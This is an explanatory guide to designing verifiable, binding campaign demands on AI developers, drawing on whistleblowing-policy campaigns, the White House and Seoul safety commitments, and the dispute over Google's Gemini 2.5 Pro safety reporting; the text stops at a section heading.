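# Designing campaign demands for AI developers: verifiable asks and substantive constraints

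## Campaign demands and the companies they address

A pressure campaign is an organised effort to make a named company change a particular practice by making it damaging for the company to continue. Campaigners present the company with a demand, or "ask", which is a specific action they want it to take or promise to take. They then keep up petitions, protests, press work and appeals to its staff and customers until the company gives way or they run out of energy. Anything the company grants in response is a concession, and a public promise about its future conduct is a commitment.

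AI campaigners borrowed much of this method from animal welfare. Groups such as The Humane League threatened to expose food companies that bought eggs from caged hens, and nearly all US food companies promised to go cage-free. When The Midas Project launched in 2024 to try the same approach on AI developers, its founder cited that record but acknowledged in a note that it was still unclear how far the food companies would keep their promises.

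One reader of the launch post doubted that the method would work on AI companies, because food brands sell to shoppers while many AI companies sell to other businesses. The reader thought these companies probably worry less about their public image than about losing staff to rivals or attracting regulation. The founder accepted the advice about employees but replied that animal groups had done best with catering firms, which sell to hospitals and universities rather than directly to the public. The founder also suggested identifying a campaign's target by asking which institution could end the campaign by adopting its demand. By that test, a campaign for a new law targets a government, even if the protesters gather outside a company's office.

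### The companies and their safety documents

The developers that recur are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Some campaigns add the French company Mistral. Outside graders go wider still, and the comparison in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) takes in the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. (The institute is a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety.)

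Much of the argument between campaigners and these companies is about documents such as frontier safety frameworks. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and responds to severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. By June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), though the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

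A system card, or model card, is the report a developer publishes on one model's abilities, tests and safeguards, normally around the time of release. It covers what the company did with that model, whereas a framework covers what the company intends to do with future models. Third-party testing is the assessment of a model by a body the developer does not control, such as the British government's AI Security Institute.

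### The groups

PauseAI is a network of national groups that wants "a temporary pause" on training the most powerful general AI systems, as its *About Us* page puts it. An earlier version of the proposal, PauseAI (2024), covered systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The group wants the pause to be global because it does not expect any country or company to risk its competitive position by pausing alone. Its main targets are therefore governments, though it also protests against individual companies over specific conduct. PauseAI deliberately keeps to a single demand because, it has argued, a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options".

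The Midas Project, a self-described watchdog nonprofit, works on a smaller scale. It picks a company that lags behind the rest of the industry and presses it to catch up. Its first target was Cognition, a start-up whose coding agent, Devin, can browse the web and run the code it writes. Cognition had published no safety policy and had not answered the group's emails. The Midas Project asked it to release a policy based on evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities). A commenter objected that Cognition mostly built on other companies' models, so the developers of those models mattered more. The Midas Project's founder largely agreed, but wanted to start with a company too small to ignore a new campaign. Cognition responded with an acceptable use policy, which sets rules for customers. This was less than the group had asked for, and the founder later conceded in a funding application that the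 campaign had not yet been strong enough.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), founded in 2024 and hosted by a German whistleblower-support organisation, helps AI company staff who want to raise concerns and presses the companies to publish their internal whistleblowing rules. Stop the AI Race organises marches in San Francisco for a conditional pause, in which each developer promises to stop if the others do too. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, expected about 140 people at the March 21, 2026 march past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Trazzi, 2026, *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*). For a later march, Trazzi instead called on the city's mayor and supervisors to enforce a pause.

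### The life of one demand

AIWI's campaign for published whistleblowing policies has already gone through most of the stages that a demand can go through.

AIWI's *AI Companies* divides openness about whistleblowing into levels. A company at Level 0 has only announced that it has a policy and given out an email address or hotline. For Level 1 it must publish the policy, including who may report and about what, who investigates and how quickly, and when staff may go to the authorities instead. For Level 2 it must also publish how many reports came in, how they ended, and how many of the people who made them complained of retaliation or left. AIWI asked for Level 1 as a minimum and treated Level 2 as the goal. It acknowledges that these levels measure only openness, so a company can score well by publishing a bad policy. AIWI also set no deadline, which makes it hard to tell whether a company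 that hasn't responded is refusing.

AIWI presented the demand publicly on July 30, 2025, at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill, according to WIN (2025), an international network of whistleblower-support groups. More than 35 signatories joined, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. The demand was addressed to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. Only OpenAI already met Level 1. It had published its policy in October 2024, after a public dispute over agreements that restricted what departing staff could say about the company, so it was not conceding to this campaign.

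No company seems to have refused AIWI outright. One sent a cease-and-desist letter, although AIWI had offered its help before and after the launch. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, described the letter in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* but would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately. When Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, whether they would publish their policies, neither replied.

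Anthropic gave the campaign part of what it wanted. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded that the company had no public whistleblowing policy but planned to share more soon. The following month Anthropic published a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its RSP. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial because other misconduct stayed under separate policies that the company had not released. AIWI welcomed this as the first such publication without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. The claim about regulators is open to doubt, because California's governor had signed SB 53, which extends whistleblower protection to AI company staff, less than three months earlier.

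Monitoring means that someone outside the company checks what it has delivered. AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of its three-page 2024 Raising Concerns Policy, and in January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a 13-page revision. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts 8 of its 13 recommendations as at least partly met. The new policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns and commits OpenAI to acknowledging a report within two business days. It still offers no route of appeal and no information on how well the system works.

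An outsider cannot determine how much of this the campaign caused. OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was already under way when the critique arrived, and AIWI, to its credit, published that. The Information wrote that the update could push other companies to follow, but at the end of that January AIWI still listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as unpublished.

After making a concession, a company keeps its commitment, breaches it or withdraws it. In its policy, Anthropic promises to check compliance through monitoring and through internal and external reviews, but AIWI cannot judge whether the company is keeping that promise until it sees some results. A company breaches a commitment if it breaks it while it is still in force, as PauseAI accused Google of doing in 2025 over its safety reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Withdrawing a commitment means openly cancelling or weakening it, as Anthropic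 did when it removed a promise to pause development from its RSP shortly before the March 2026 march. Withdrawals are not rare. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute concluded that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic ranked highest in the institute's assessment, with a C+.

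### The White House and Seoul commitments

When campaigners accuse a company of breaking a promise, the promise often comes from one of two sets that companies made at the request of governments.

The Biden administration obtained the first set of voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 signatories in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Neither xAI nor Mistral is on the list, so a campaign against either cannot appeal to these commitments.

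There are eight commitments:

- to have insiders and outsiders attack the company's models in search of dangerous failures ("red-teaming");
- to share information about risks with governments and other companies;
- to guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it;
- to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images;
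- to report publicly on what models can do, where they fail and how the company tested them;
- to do research on risks to society, including bias and privacy;
- to put AI to work on large problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

The commitments are narrower in scope than that list suggests. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company some way behind the leaders could keep releasing models that the commitments didn't cover. The September text instead compared new models with the company's own most advanced model. The signatories said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, and the later repeal of Biden's executive order on AI did not undo them. But the White House set no penalty for ignoring the commitments and no way to monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues scored the companies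 on what they had publicly disclosed, and the average score was 53%.

The second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, dates from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which Britain co-hosted. Google and other technology companies signed them, promising among other things to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them and to explain what part outsiders such as governments play in the assessment. These commitments are also voluntary, and PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* points out that no jurisdiction enforces them. Binding rules have since come to cover some of the same subjects. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that by January 2026, California and EU law covered model evaluations, risk management, incident reports and whistleblower protection at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and others.

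### The kinds of demand

| Kind | What campaigners ask the company to do |
|---|---|
| Publication | Release a safety framework, or a system card with each new model |
| Whistleblowing | Publish the internal policy for raising concerns, and figures on how it works |
| Testing | Let an outside body test a model before release |
| Resource shares | Put a fixed share of computing power, staff or spending into safety |
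| Governance | Give an independent board, a trust or a nonprofit real power over management |
| Lobbying | Bring its lobbying into line with its public statements on safety |
| Pause | Stop training more powerful models, outright or under stated conditions |

These demands differ widely in how much a company would have to give up and how easily outsiders could tell whether it had complied. AIWI's Level 1 asks a company to put its existing whistleblowing policy on its website. Anyone can check whether the policy is there, and the company gives up very little because, as AIWI argues, such policies contain no trade secrets. But a company can publish an admirable policy and still treat its whistleblowers badly.

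On its event page, Stop The AI Race demands that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other lab does the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, admired the demand's precision and would not have joined a march against AI in general. A company that paused would give up its main line of work for the duration. But the marchers first ask for a statement, which a chief executive can make in one sentence and which requires almost no change from the company as long as a single rival carries on. According to SFist (2026), the group reports that Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, has already said he would be open to the idea.

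Checking the pause itself would be much harder than checking the statement. In March 2023 more than 1,100 people, including Musk, signed an open letter calling for a "verifiable" halt of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Fortune (2023) noted that the signatories did not explain how the verification would work. It is difficult to draft a demand that an outsider can check and that also makes the company act against its short-run interest when it otherwise would not.

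## What makes a demand verifiable

A demand is verifiable if a named outsider can determine, yes or no, whether the company has met it, using evidence available by a stated date. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) uses a looser standard, defining a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can judge, with varying certainty, from evidence and argument. A campaign needs a more definite answer because it eventually has to tell its supporters whether the company met the demand.

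### Four tests

A verifiable demand has to name an act that outsiders can observe, such as publishing a document or signing a contract with a testing body. Asking a company to "prioritise safety" doesn't meet this standard, because the company can say it does so without having done anything in particular.

The criterion has to be decidable, meaning two fair-minded people with the same evidence would reach the same answer. "Allow adequate outside testing" fails because it doesn't specify how much testing is adequate.

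The evidence has to arrive while it can still affect decisions. Technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord to protect the 2024 elections from deceptive AI content. One outside assessment, the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), came out in February 2025, after those elections. Similarly, if a developer publishes test results a month after releasing a model, no one can use them to argue against the release.

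Finally, someone independent of the company has to be able to see the evidence. The number of people who can see it greatly affects what a campaign can ask for.

### Who does the checking

A demand is publicly verifiable if anyone can check whether a company has met it. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not done so. The same companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The public has no comparable way to check that promise, because each company sets its own thresholds and does much of the measuring in private.

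In delegated verification, an auditor or a government body examines evidence the public can't see and reports a conclusion. Brundage and Avin's group recommended outside auditing as an alternative to letting developers assess their own claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) takes up the idea for safety and security practices at the leading AI companies. The public has to trust the auditor, so it matters who pays the auditor, what the company lets it see and whether it may publish a bad result.

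Self-report, where the company says it has complied and no one else checks, is the weakest level. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, had little besides self-reports to work with when it assessed the elections accord. It accepted the companies' written claims as truthful and did not check them against outside information. It still found that several companies reported no progress and that others left key commitments out of their self-assessments. In an earlier analysis, it had noted that the accord contained no duty to report and no benchmarks for tracking progress.

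*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI developers' safety policies. The developers define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results. Self-reports still have some value if they are specific, because a precise false statement gives the company's employees and critics something to disprove.

### Scoring the White House commitments

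Wang and colleagues tried to turn the eight White House commitments into yes-or-no questions. They took 30 excerpts from the text as indicators and scored the 16 signatories on each. A company got a 1 if it had published enough evidence by December 31, 2024, and a 0 otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at each company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1.

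Two of the four researchers separately scored all 480 items and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole group then discussed the rest. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

Their treatment of information sharing shows how much a vague promise leaves out. The companies had agreed to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Almost any meeting with an official could count as working toward that. For the government half of the promise, Wang and colleagues therefore set conditions:

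- the information must not already be public;
- it must concern safety risks, what the systems can do or attempts to defeat their safeguards;
- the company must share it through a lasting channel, on its own initiative;
- the main purpose must be safety.

Stability AI scored zero even though it had taken part in a Senate forum on AI, because it had not initiated the contact and the contact was not ongoing. Palantir also scored zero, since its extensive dealings with the US government were sales. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed, through memoranda that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to their models. The public can confirm that the memoranda exist, but only the institute knows what the companies have shown it.

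Companies' overall scores varied widely around the 53% average. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments were far apart:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
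| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Work on large social problems | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting vulnerabilities | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% (17% in the abstract) |

The two average scores for model weights differ because of how one company, Palantir, was scored. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero. The detailed results give 22.9%, and the score tables show ten companies at zero. Those tables give Palantir full marks by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Changing its three scores to zero lowers the average to 17%. Stability AI, which releases model weights openly, did not get full marks by default and scored zero.

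Default marks also inflate the score in the top row of the table. Several companies passed because their flagship models do not produce sound or images. Among the eight companies whose models do, the average was 83.9%.

Companies that signed in the first round scored 69.0% on average, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in the second. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score partly reflects things the company would have done anyway.

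### What the scores measure

These scores measure what companies disclosed. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without disclosing it and score zero on them. Salesforce said it had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no credit because it had not shown that they covered the required kinds of risk.

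A company can also score well because it publishes a lot. OpenAI earned the point for advancing AI safety research because it had written its Preparedness Framework. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it had partnered with child-protection groups, even though, as Wang and colleagues note, end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's score of 83.3% therefore means that the researchers found adequate public evidence for 25 of 30 items, not that the company did five-sixths of what it had promised.

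The researchers knew this and defended the method as fair, since each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. The method also gives companies a reason to publish more. But later grades have the same limitation. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades relied largely on public material and company disclosures, and Axios reported that four of the nine companies (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not answer the institute's supplementary survey.

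Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that campaigners could also use. A commitment should state a specific goal and what evidence would show that the company has reached it. It should also fit the company, or at least the company's place in the supply chain, so that a firm without its own models isn't asked to guard model weights. And it should allow public verification, for example through a report six months after signing that lists what the company did under each commitment. They want the report to show whether the company changed its conduct or was already doing these things. They point to Anthropic's web page tracking its voluntary commitments as a good example of the format but add that the page does not prove that Anthropic has met them.

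### Three hard cases

A full public description of how a company protects its model weights would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they found at least one company that had disclosed enough to pass each of their three indicators. Anthropic had said that it had a programme to detect insider threats, and OpenAI had described a system that controls which staff can access the weights. The public can therefore check whether a company claims to have certain controls, but an auditor with access to the systems would need to test whether those controls would stop a capable attacker.

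A commitment to "empowering" a safety team is harder to verify, because the word does not name a specific action. The White House text says only that companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of a product. Wang and colleagues looked for an explicitly named team with adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed because it had described a Safety and Security Committee but no trust and safety team, which suggests that a criterion made specific enough to check can easily come to depend on what a team is called. A team's power shows when it objects to a launch that management wants, and outsiders rarely see that happen. A campaign could ask for something narrower, such as a right for the team to delay a release and a record of every time management overruled it, which an auditor could inspect.

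A demand to publish a document is easy to verify, and it passes all four tests as long as the campaign sets a date. As with AIWI's Level 1, though, the document may be poor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks that twelve companies had published after Seoul and found many commitments too vague for a reader to determine whether the company had kept them. All twelve companies would have met a demand that asked only for "a safety framework".

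### Do checkable demands distort effort?

Critics can object that verifiability misdirects safety work. A company has limited safety staff, and if campaigners reward whatever outsiders can count, managers will assign those staff to produce it, and work that is harder to see will suffer. The countable item is a proxy for the result people want, and a company can deliver the proxy without the result.

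The White House scores contain an example of such a gap. All 16 companies passed the indicator for joining a forum on safety standards, because all of them belonged to a consortium attached to the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven (43.8%) passed the indicator for belonging to a forum whose members share sensitive information about risks, because Wang and colleagues found no clear sign that the consortium's members did so. A campaign that had demanded membership in a safety forum would have succeeded at all 16 companies but learned very little about whether they were warning one another of dangers.

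This doesn't show that the proxy drew effort away from anything. Joining a consortium may require almost nothing of a company, and the researchers wrote their criteria after the companies had acted, so nobody was working towards these scores. A proper test of the objection would compare how companies used their safety staff before and after a campaign began measuring them. The objection is plausible without that evidence, but the size of any such effect is unknown.

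A campaign can delegate some of the checking to an auditor bound by confidentiality, who can read incident logs, try to break into the systems that hold the model weights, and interview safety staff in private. The campaign can then make demands about the result itself, not just about what is visible from outside. Brundage, Avin and their colleagues also proposed technical aids, including audit trails that record how a developer built and deployed a system, and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. These would make an auditor less reliant on the company's word.

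Delegating verification to auditors has limits too. Auditors usually work from a list of criteria, and a company can prepare for an audit just as it can for a public scorecard. Brundage and colleagues conceded in 2020 that "not all important claims admit verification" and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. An auditor can confirm that a safety team has the right to delay a launch, but can only guess from the company's past behavior whether the chief executive will respect that right when a rival is about to release a better model.

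## Writing a demand with observable terms and a deadline

A complete demand answers nine questions, and a company can use any unanswered one as a way out:

- who has to act;
- what they have to do;
- which models the demand covers;
- what event triggers the duty;
- what evidence the company must produce;
- by when;
- who checks it;
- what counts as failure;
- how much notice the company must give before it changes or drops the promise.

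Campaigners in other fields use shorter lists. The advice at a ministerial conference on road safety was that commitments should ideally be "SMART" (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound). That list doesn't cover who checks the commitments or what happens if a government changes its mind. The Global Alliance of NGOs for Road Safety did the checking itself. Its *Analysis of commitments made at the 4th Global Ministerial Conference* describes how two staff members listened to each session and the alliance used a standard form to assess every commitment.

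Google's promises at the 2024 Seoul summit covered only some of the nine questions, and its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 led to a long argument about the rest.

### Five months of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, labelled it "experimental" and published nothing about its safety tests. Within days it opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions according to TIME. On April 2 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Gemini's head of product, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch that experimental releases let Google collect feedback and that the company would publish a model card when the model went into production.

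Fortune also asked Google whether British or American government testers had examined the model. Google did not answer, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on April 9 in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google had given earlier generations of Gemini to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to evaluate.

The model card came out on April 16, 22 days after the release. It accompanied a "preview" version that PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* describes as essentially the same model. The card had a brief section on safety tests and did not mention outside testers. On April 28, Google replaced it with a 17-page document that reported specific evaluations and "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. Google published more technical reports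 up to June, but according to PauseAI, none named the testers or stated whether a government had been involved.

On June 30, PauseAI held what it called its biggest protest yet, outside DeepMind's London office. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* lists three demands, which the group's British branch repeated on August 29 in an open letter to Demis Hassabis. Volunteers had emailed their MPs, and 60 parliamentarians had signed by then. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, from both houses at Westminster and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

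Google finally named some testers when TIME covered the letter, saying it had shared the model with UK AISI and outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It said UK AISI received the model only after the March 25 release. TIME doesn't give the exact date of that access or any dates for the other testers, so it is unclear whether anyone outside Google tested the model before the public could use it.

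A Google spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The spokesperson didn't say when the checks took place, so the statement is consistent with what Google told TIME about UK AISI.

### Which promises Google broke

The clearest breach concerns paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits signatories to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" are involved in assessing their models' risks. The words "if at all" allow a company to comply by announcing that no outsider took part, but it still has to give some explanation. For five months Google would not say whether any government had tested the model, which PauseAI calls an explicit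 violation. Google's best defence is that paragraph VIII sets no date, so an explanation in August still counts. On that reading, a company could keep the promise years after retiring the model, which can't be what the governments at Seoul intended.

The charge under paragraph I is weaker. Signatories promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider external evaluations "as appropriate", including by independent evaluators or their home governments. Google says it ran its own tests before the release, and "as appropriate" lets the company decide whether external tests were needed. Google's home government is American, so giving UK AISI late access did not contradict the wording. PauseAI itself claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of this paragraph. "As appropriate" also qualifies the promise to assess risks "before and during training", and *What information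 should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) is devoted to what companies should disclose at that stage.

It is also arguable whether 22 days was too long to wait for the model card. The Seoul signatories affirmed that they would publicly report what their models can do and where they fail, but they didn't say when. Google's White House promise to report on its models set no date either. Paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments also lets companies withhold information if publishing it would raise risks or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and each company decides for itself whether that test is met.

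Doshi's explanation depended on the word "experimental", and the commitments do not define deployment. The parliamentarians replied that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". Their argument is stronger, because Google was offering the model to all its free users.

### Was it worth a campaign?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected to the letter. He thought that most of the risk comes from companies using new models internally, so public release is a poor moment to demand information. He doubted that Google had necessarily broken its promise to report, since it hadn't said when it would do so. He also thought that Google was at worst the third-best company at publishing evaluation results, and that Meta and xAI were far worse.

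After others pointed him to PauseAI's background document, he agreed that Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, but added that he perhaps didn't care much about those commitments. His point about internal use still stands. The letter's defenders replied that Google had made a promise about public releases, and that campaigners have the most leverage where a promise already exists.

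PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies and had picked Google because DeepMind's London headquarters were close by. That is a sensible reason for a British group that wants British politicians to sign, but it means we can learn little from the campaign about how Google compares with its rivals. When the letter came out, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research, a research tool, 22 days after launch, the same delay as for Google's first model card.

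The letter's three demands also have gaps. The signatories ask Google to define a model as deployed once it is "publicly accessible", which might not cover a model sold only to selected businesses. They ask it to publish "a specific timeline" for future safety reports, which Google could satisfy by promising each report within a year. They also ask Google to name the testers of every release and give the exact timing of their tests. This third demand is much more precise, but it doesn't specify when Google must publish the names. The letter also sets no deadline for a reply. Google addressed none of the three demands in its statements to TIME and Fortune.

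### The one Seoul promise with a date

The Seoul signatories did accept one deadline. Their safety frameworks were due by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025.

That day, The Midas Project published an online report card on the sixteen original signatories. Its executive director, Tyler Johnston (tylerjohnston on LessWrong), said the grades reflected the quality of each written policy and, where there was evidence, how the company had carried it out. He called the result "one opinionated take" and advised readers not to take the grades too seriously.

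According to The Midas Project (2025), ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, lists four of the ten as partly compliant and six as having fallen short.

Counting published policies takes less judgment than grading them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed policies from ten of the original sixteen in about March 2025, if xAI's draft counts. The other six had published none, which matches the number of Fs.

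The deadline let The Midas Project give its verdict on the day the promise fell due, without arguing about how long a company may reasonably take. It may also have hurried companies along, since Meta and Google both published framework documents shortly before the summit. But it could not ensure that the documents were good. Meta promised certain security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable", and Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies did the same. Johnston asked whether policies with such disclaimers fulfil the commitment, which is unclear because the Seoul text doesn't define failure.

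A company's own deadline works the same way. xAI released only a draft in February and gave itself until May 10 to finish it. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that xAI missed the date, that The Midas Project pointed this out, and that the lapse was in the news by May 14.

The record has since improved, at least on paper. The British government's list of signatories grew to twenty with an update on February 7, 2025, three days before the deadline. The commitments don't specify whether late signatories had to meet the same date. xAI has finished its framework, but the Future of Life Institute still gave the company a failing grade in July 2026, and it dropped from fourth place to seventh, according to Axios.

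### Paragraph VIII as a demand

A campaign could turn the promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part into the following demand. The numbers are illustrative.

> We ask Google to adopt this commitment publicly within 60 days. For every general-purpose model that Google releases under a new name or version number, the chief executive of Google DeepMind will publish a testing statement on the model's web page by the moment of release. The statement will list each government body and outside organisation that has tested the model, the version it tested, and the dates its access began and ended. If no outsider tested the model before release, the statement will include that fact. "Release" means the first time that anyone other than Google's staff and up to 1,000 invited testers can use the model, whether Google calls it experimental, a preview or a product. Before more than 100 employees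 use a model in their daily work, Google will send the same statement in confidence to the UK AI Security Institute, which may announce publicly if Google has failed to send it. Any organisation that has tested a model may say publicly whether the statement describes its part accurately. If a statement is missing, late or incomplete, Google has broken this commitment, even if it corrects the statement afterwards. Google will announce any change to the commitment 90 days in advance, and the change will not apply to models it has already released.

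Under this wording, Google would have broken its promise on March 25, 2025, and anyone with a web browser could have confirmed it that day. Google could still have complied by publishing one sentence admitting that no outsider had tested the model. The demand requires the company to disclose outside testing but not to allow any, which would be a separate and larger demand.

Each added term gives the company another reason not to sign:

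| Question | What the Seoul text provides | What the new wording costs the company |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The organisation | One executive takes the blame |
| What act? | "Explain" | It must name testers, some of whom may want confidentiality |
| Which models? | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | It must write statements for lesser models too |
| What trigger? | None | It can't use a label such as "experimental" to postpone the duty |
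| What evidence? | None specified | Outsiders can see how short the testing was |
| By when? | No date | A missing statement can hold up a launch |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Testers can contradict the company |
| What is failure? | Not defined | A late correction earns no credit |
| What notice? | Public updates with reasons, at any time | It stays bound for 90 days while rivals change course |

No one seems to have offered the Seoul signatories wording this specific, so any ranking of the terms by how hard companies would find them to accept is guesswork. The terms on timing, release and internal use would probably meet the most resistance, because they affect when a company can release or use a new model.

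#### The date

One participant in the argument over the PauseAI letter preferred a deadline of a month after release. They expected a release-day deadline to make companies rush their evaluations and force safety staff to set poor priorities. This is a fair concern about full test reports, but the exact limit determines which reports count as late. Google's first model card and OpenAI's Deep Research report, both published after 22 days, would have met a 30-day deadline, while Google's fuller document, published after 34 days, would have missed it. A list of testers needs no further analysis, because the company already knows who they are. A campaign could therefore ask for the list on release day and the full results within 30 days, and accept that many people will use the model before they can read the results.

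#### Release and preview

Doshi had a point that companies learn from early users. The allowance for 1,000 invited testers lets a company keep learning this way, though less than it would from millions of people. The definition also covers sales to selected businesses, which "publicly accessible" might not cover. It also stops a company from resetting the deadline by turning an experimental model into a preview.

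Companies can also argue about which models count. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Tying the duty to a new name or number avoids that argument, but it creates paperwork for models that may pose little risk and misses updates released under the same name. OpenAI launched an improved o1 on December 17, 2024, twelve days after publishing the system card, and later acknowledged that outside red-teamers had worked on a near-final version, not the one it released. Under the demand, the company must therefore state which version each organisation tested.

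#### Internal use

Stein-Perlman's objection applies fully here, since a company may use a powerful model internally for months before the public hears of it. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. Outsiders can't see when that use begins, so someone with access to confidential information would have to check compliance. Even UK AISI would depend on Google to count its internal users honestly, and Google would have to tell a foreign government about unreleased products. A campaign that insists on this term may lose the company's agreement to everything else, so it makes sense to put it in a separate demand.

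#### Notice

The Seoul signatories may change their approach without warning, as long as they explain why in public updates. Even this duty is hard to enforce if a company edits a document without announcing it. When OpenAI revised the o1 system card, Johnston found that the web page still carried its original December 5 date. A section marked as added on December 19 had actually appeared in early January, judging by archived copies. A three-month notice period would give staff, journalists and campaigners time to object before a change takes effect, but the company would have to keep a rule for three months after deciding it was a mistake.

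If Google rejected the full text, a campaign could drop the named executive and shorten the notice period without losing much. The campaign should insist on the release-day deadline and the definition of release, because Google's two best excuses in 2025 were that the promise had no date and that the model was only experimental.

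## What makes a commitment a real constraint

A commitment is a substantive constraint if it makes a company act against its short-run interest in a way it otherwise would not. To recognise one, a campaigner has to ask whether the company would have done the same anyway, what it gives up by keeping the commitment, and how hard it is to withdraw.

A commitment can fail on any of these counts. If OpenAI had promised AIWI the whistleblowing policy revision that it says was already under way, the promise would have changed nothing. AIWI's Level 1 fails on the second count because it requires so little of a company. A promise to pause hardly binds a chief executive who can cancel it in a blog post, however large a sacrifice keeping it would require.

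### Costly signals

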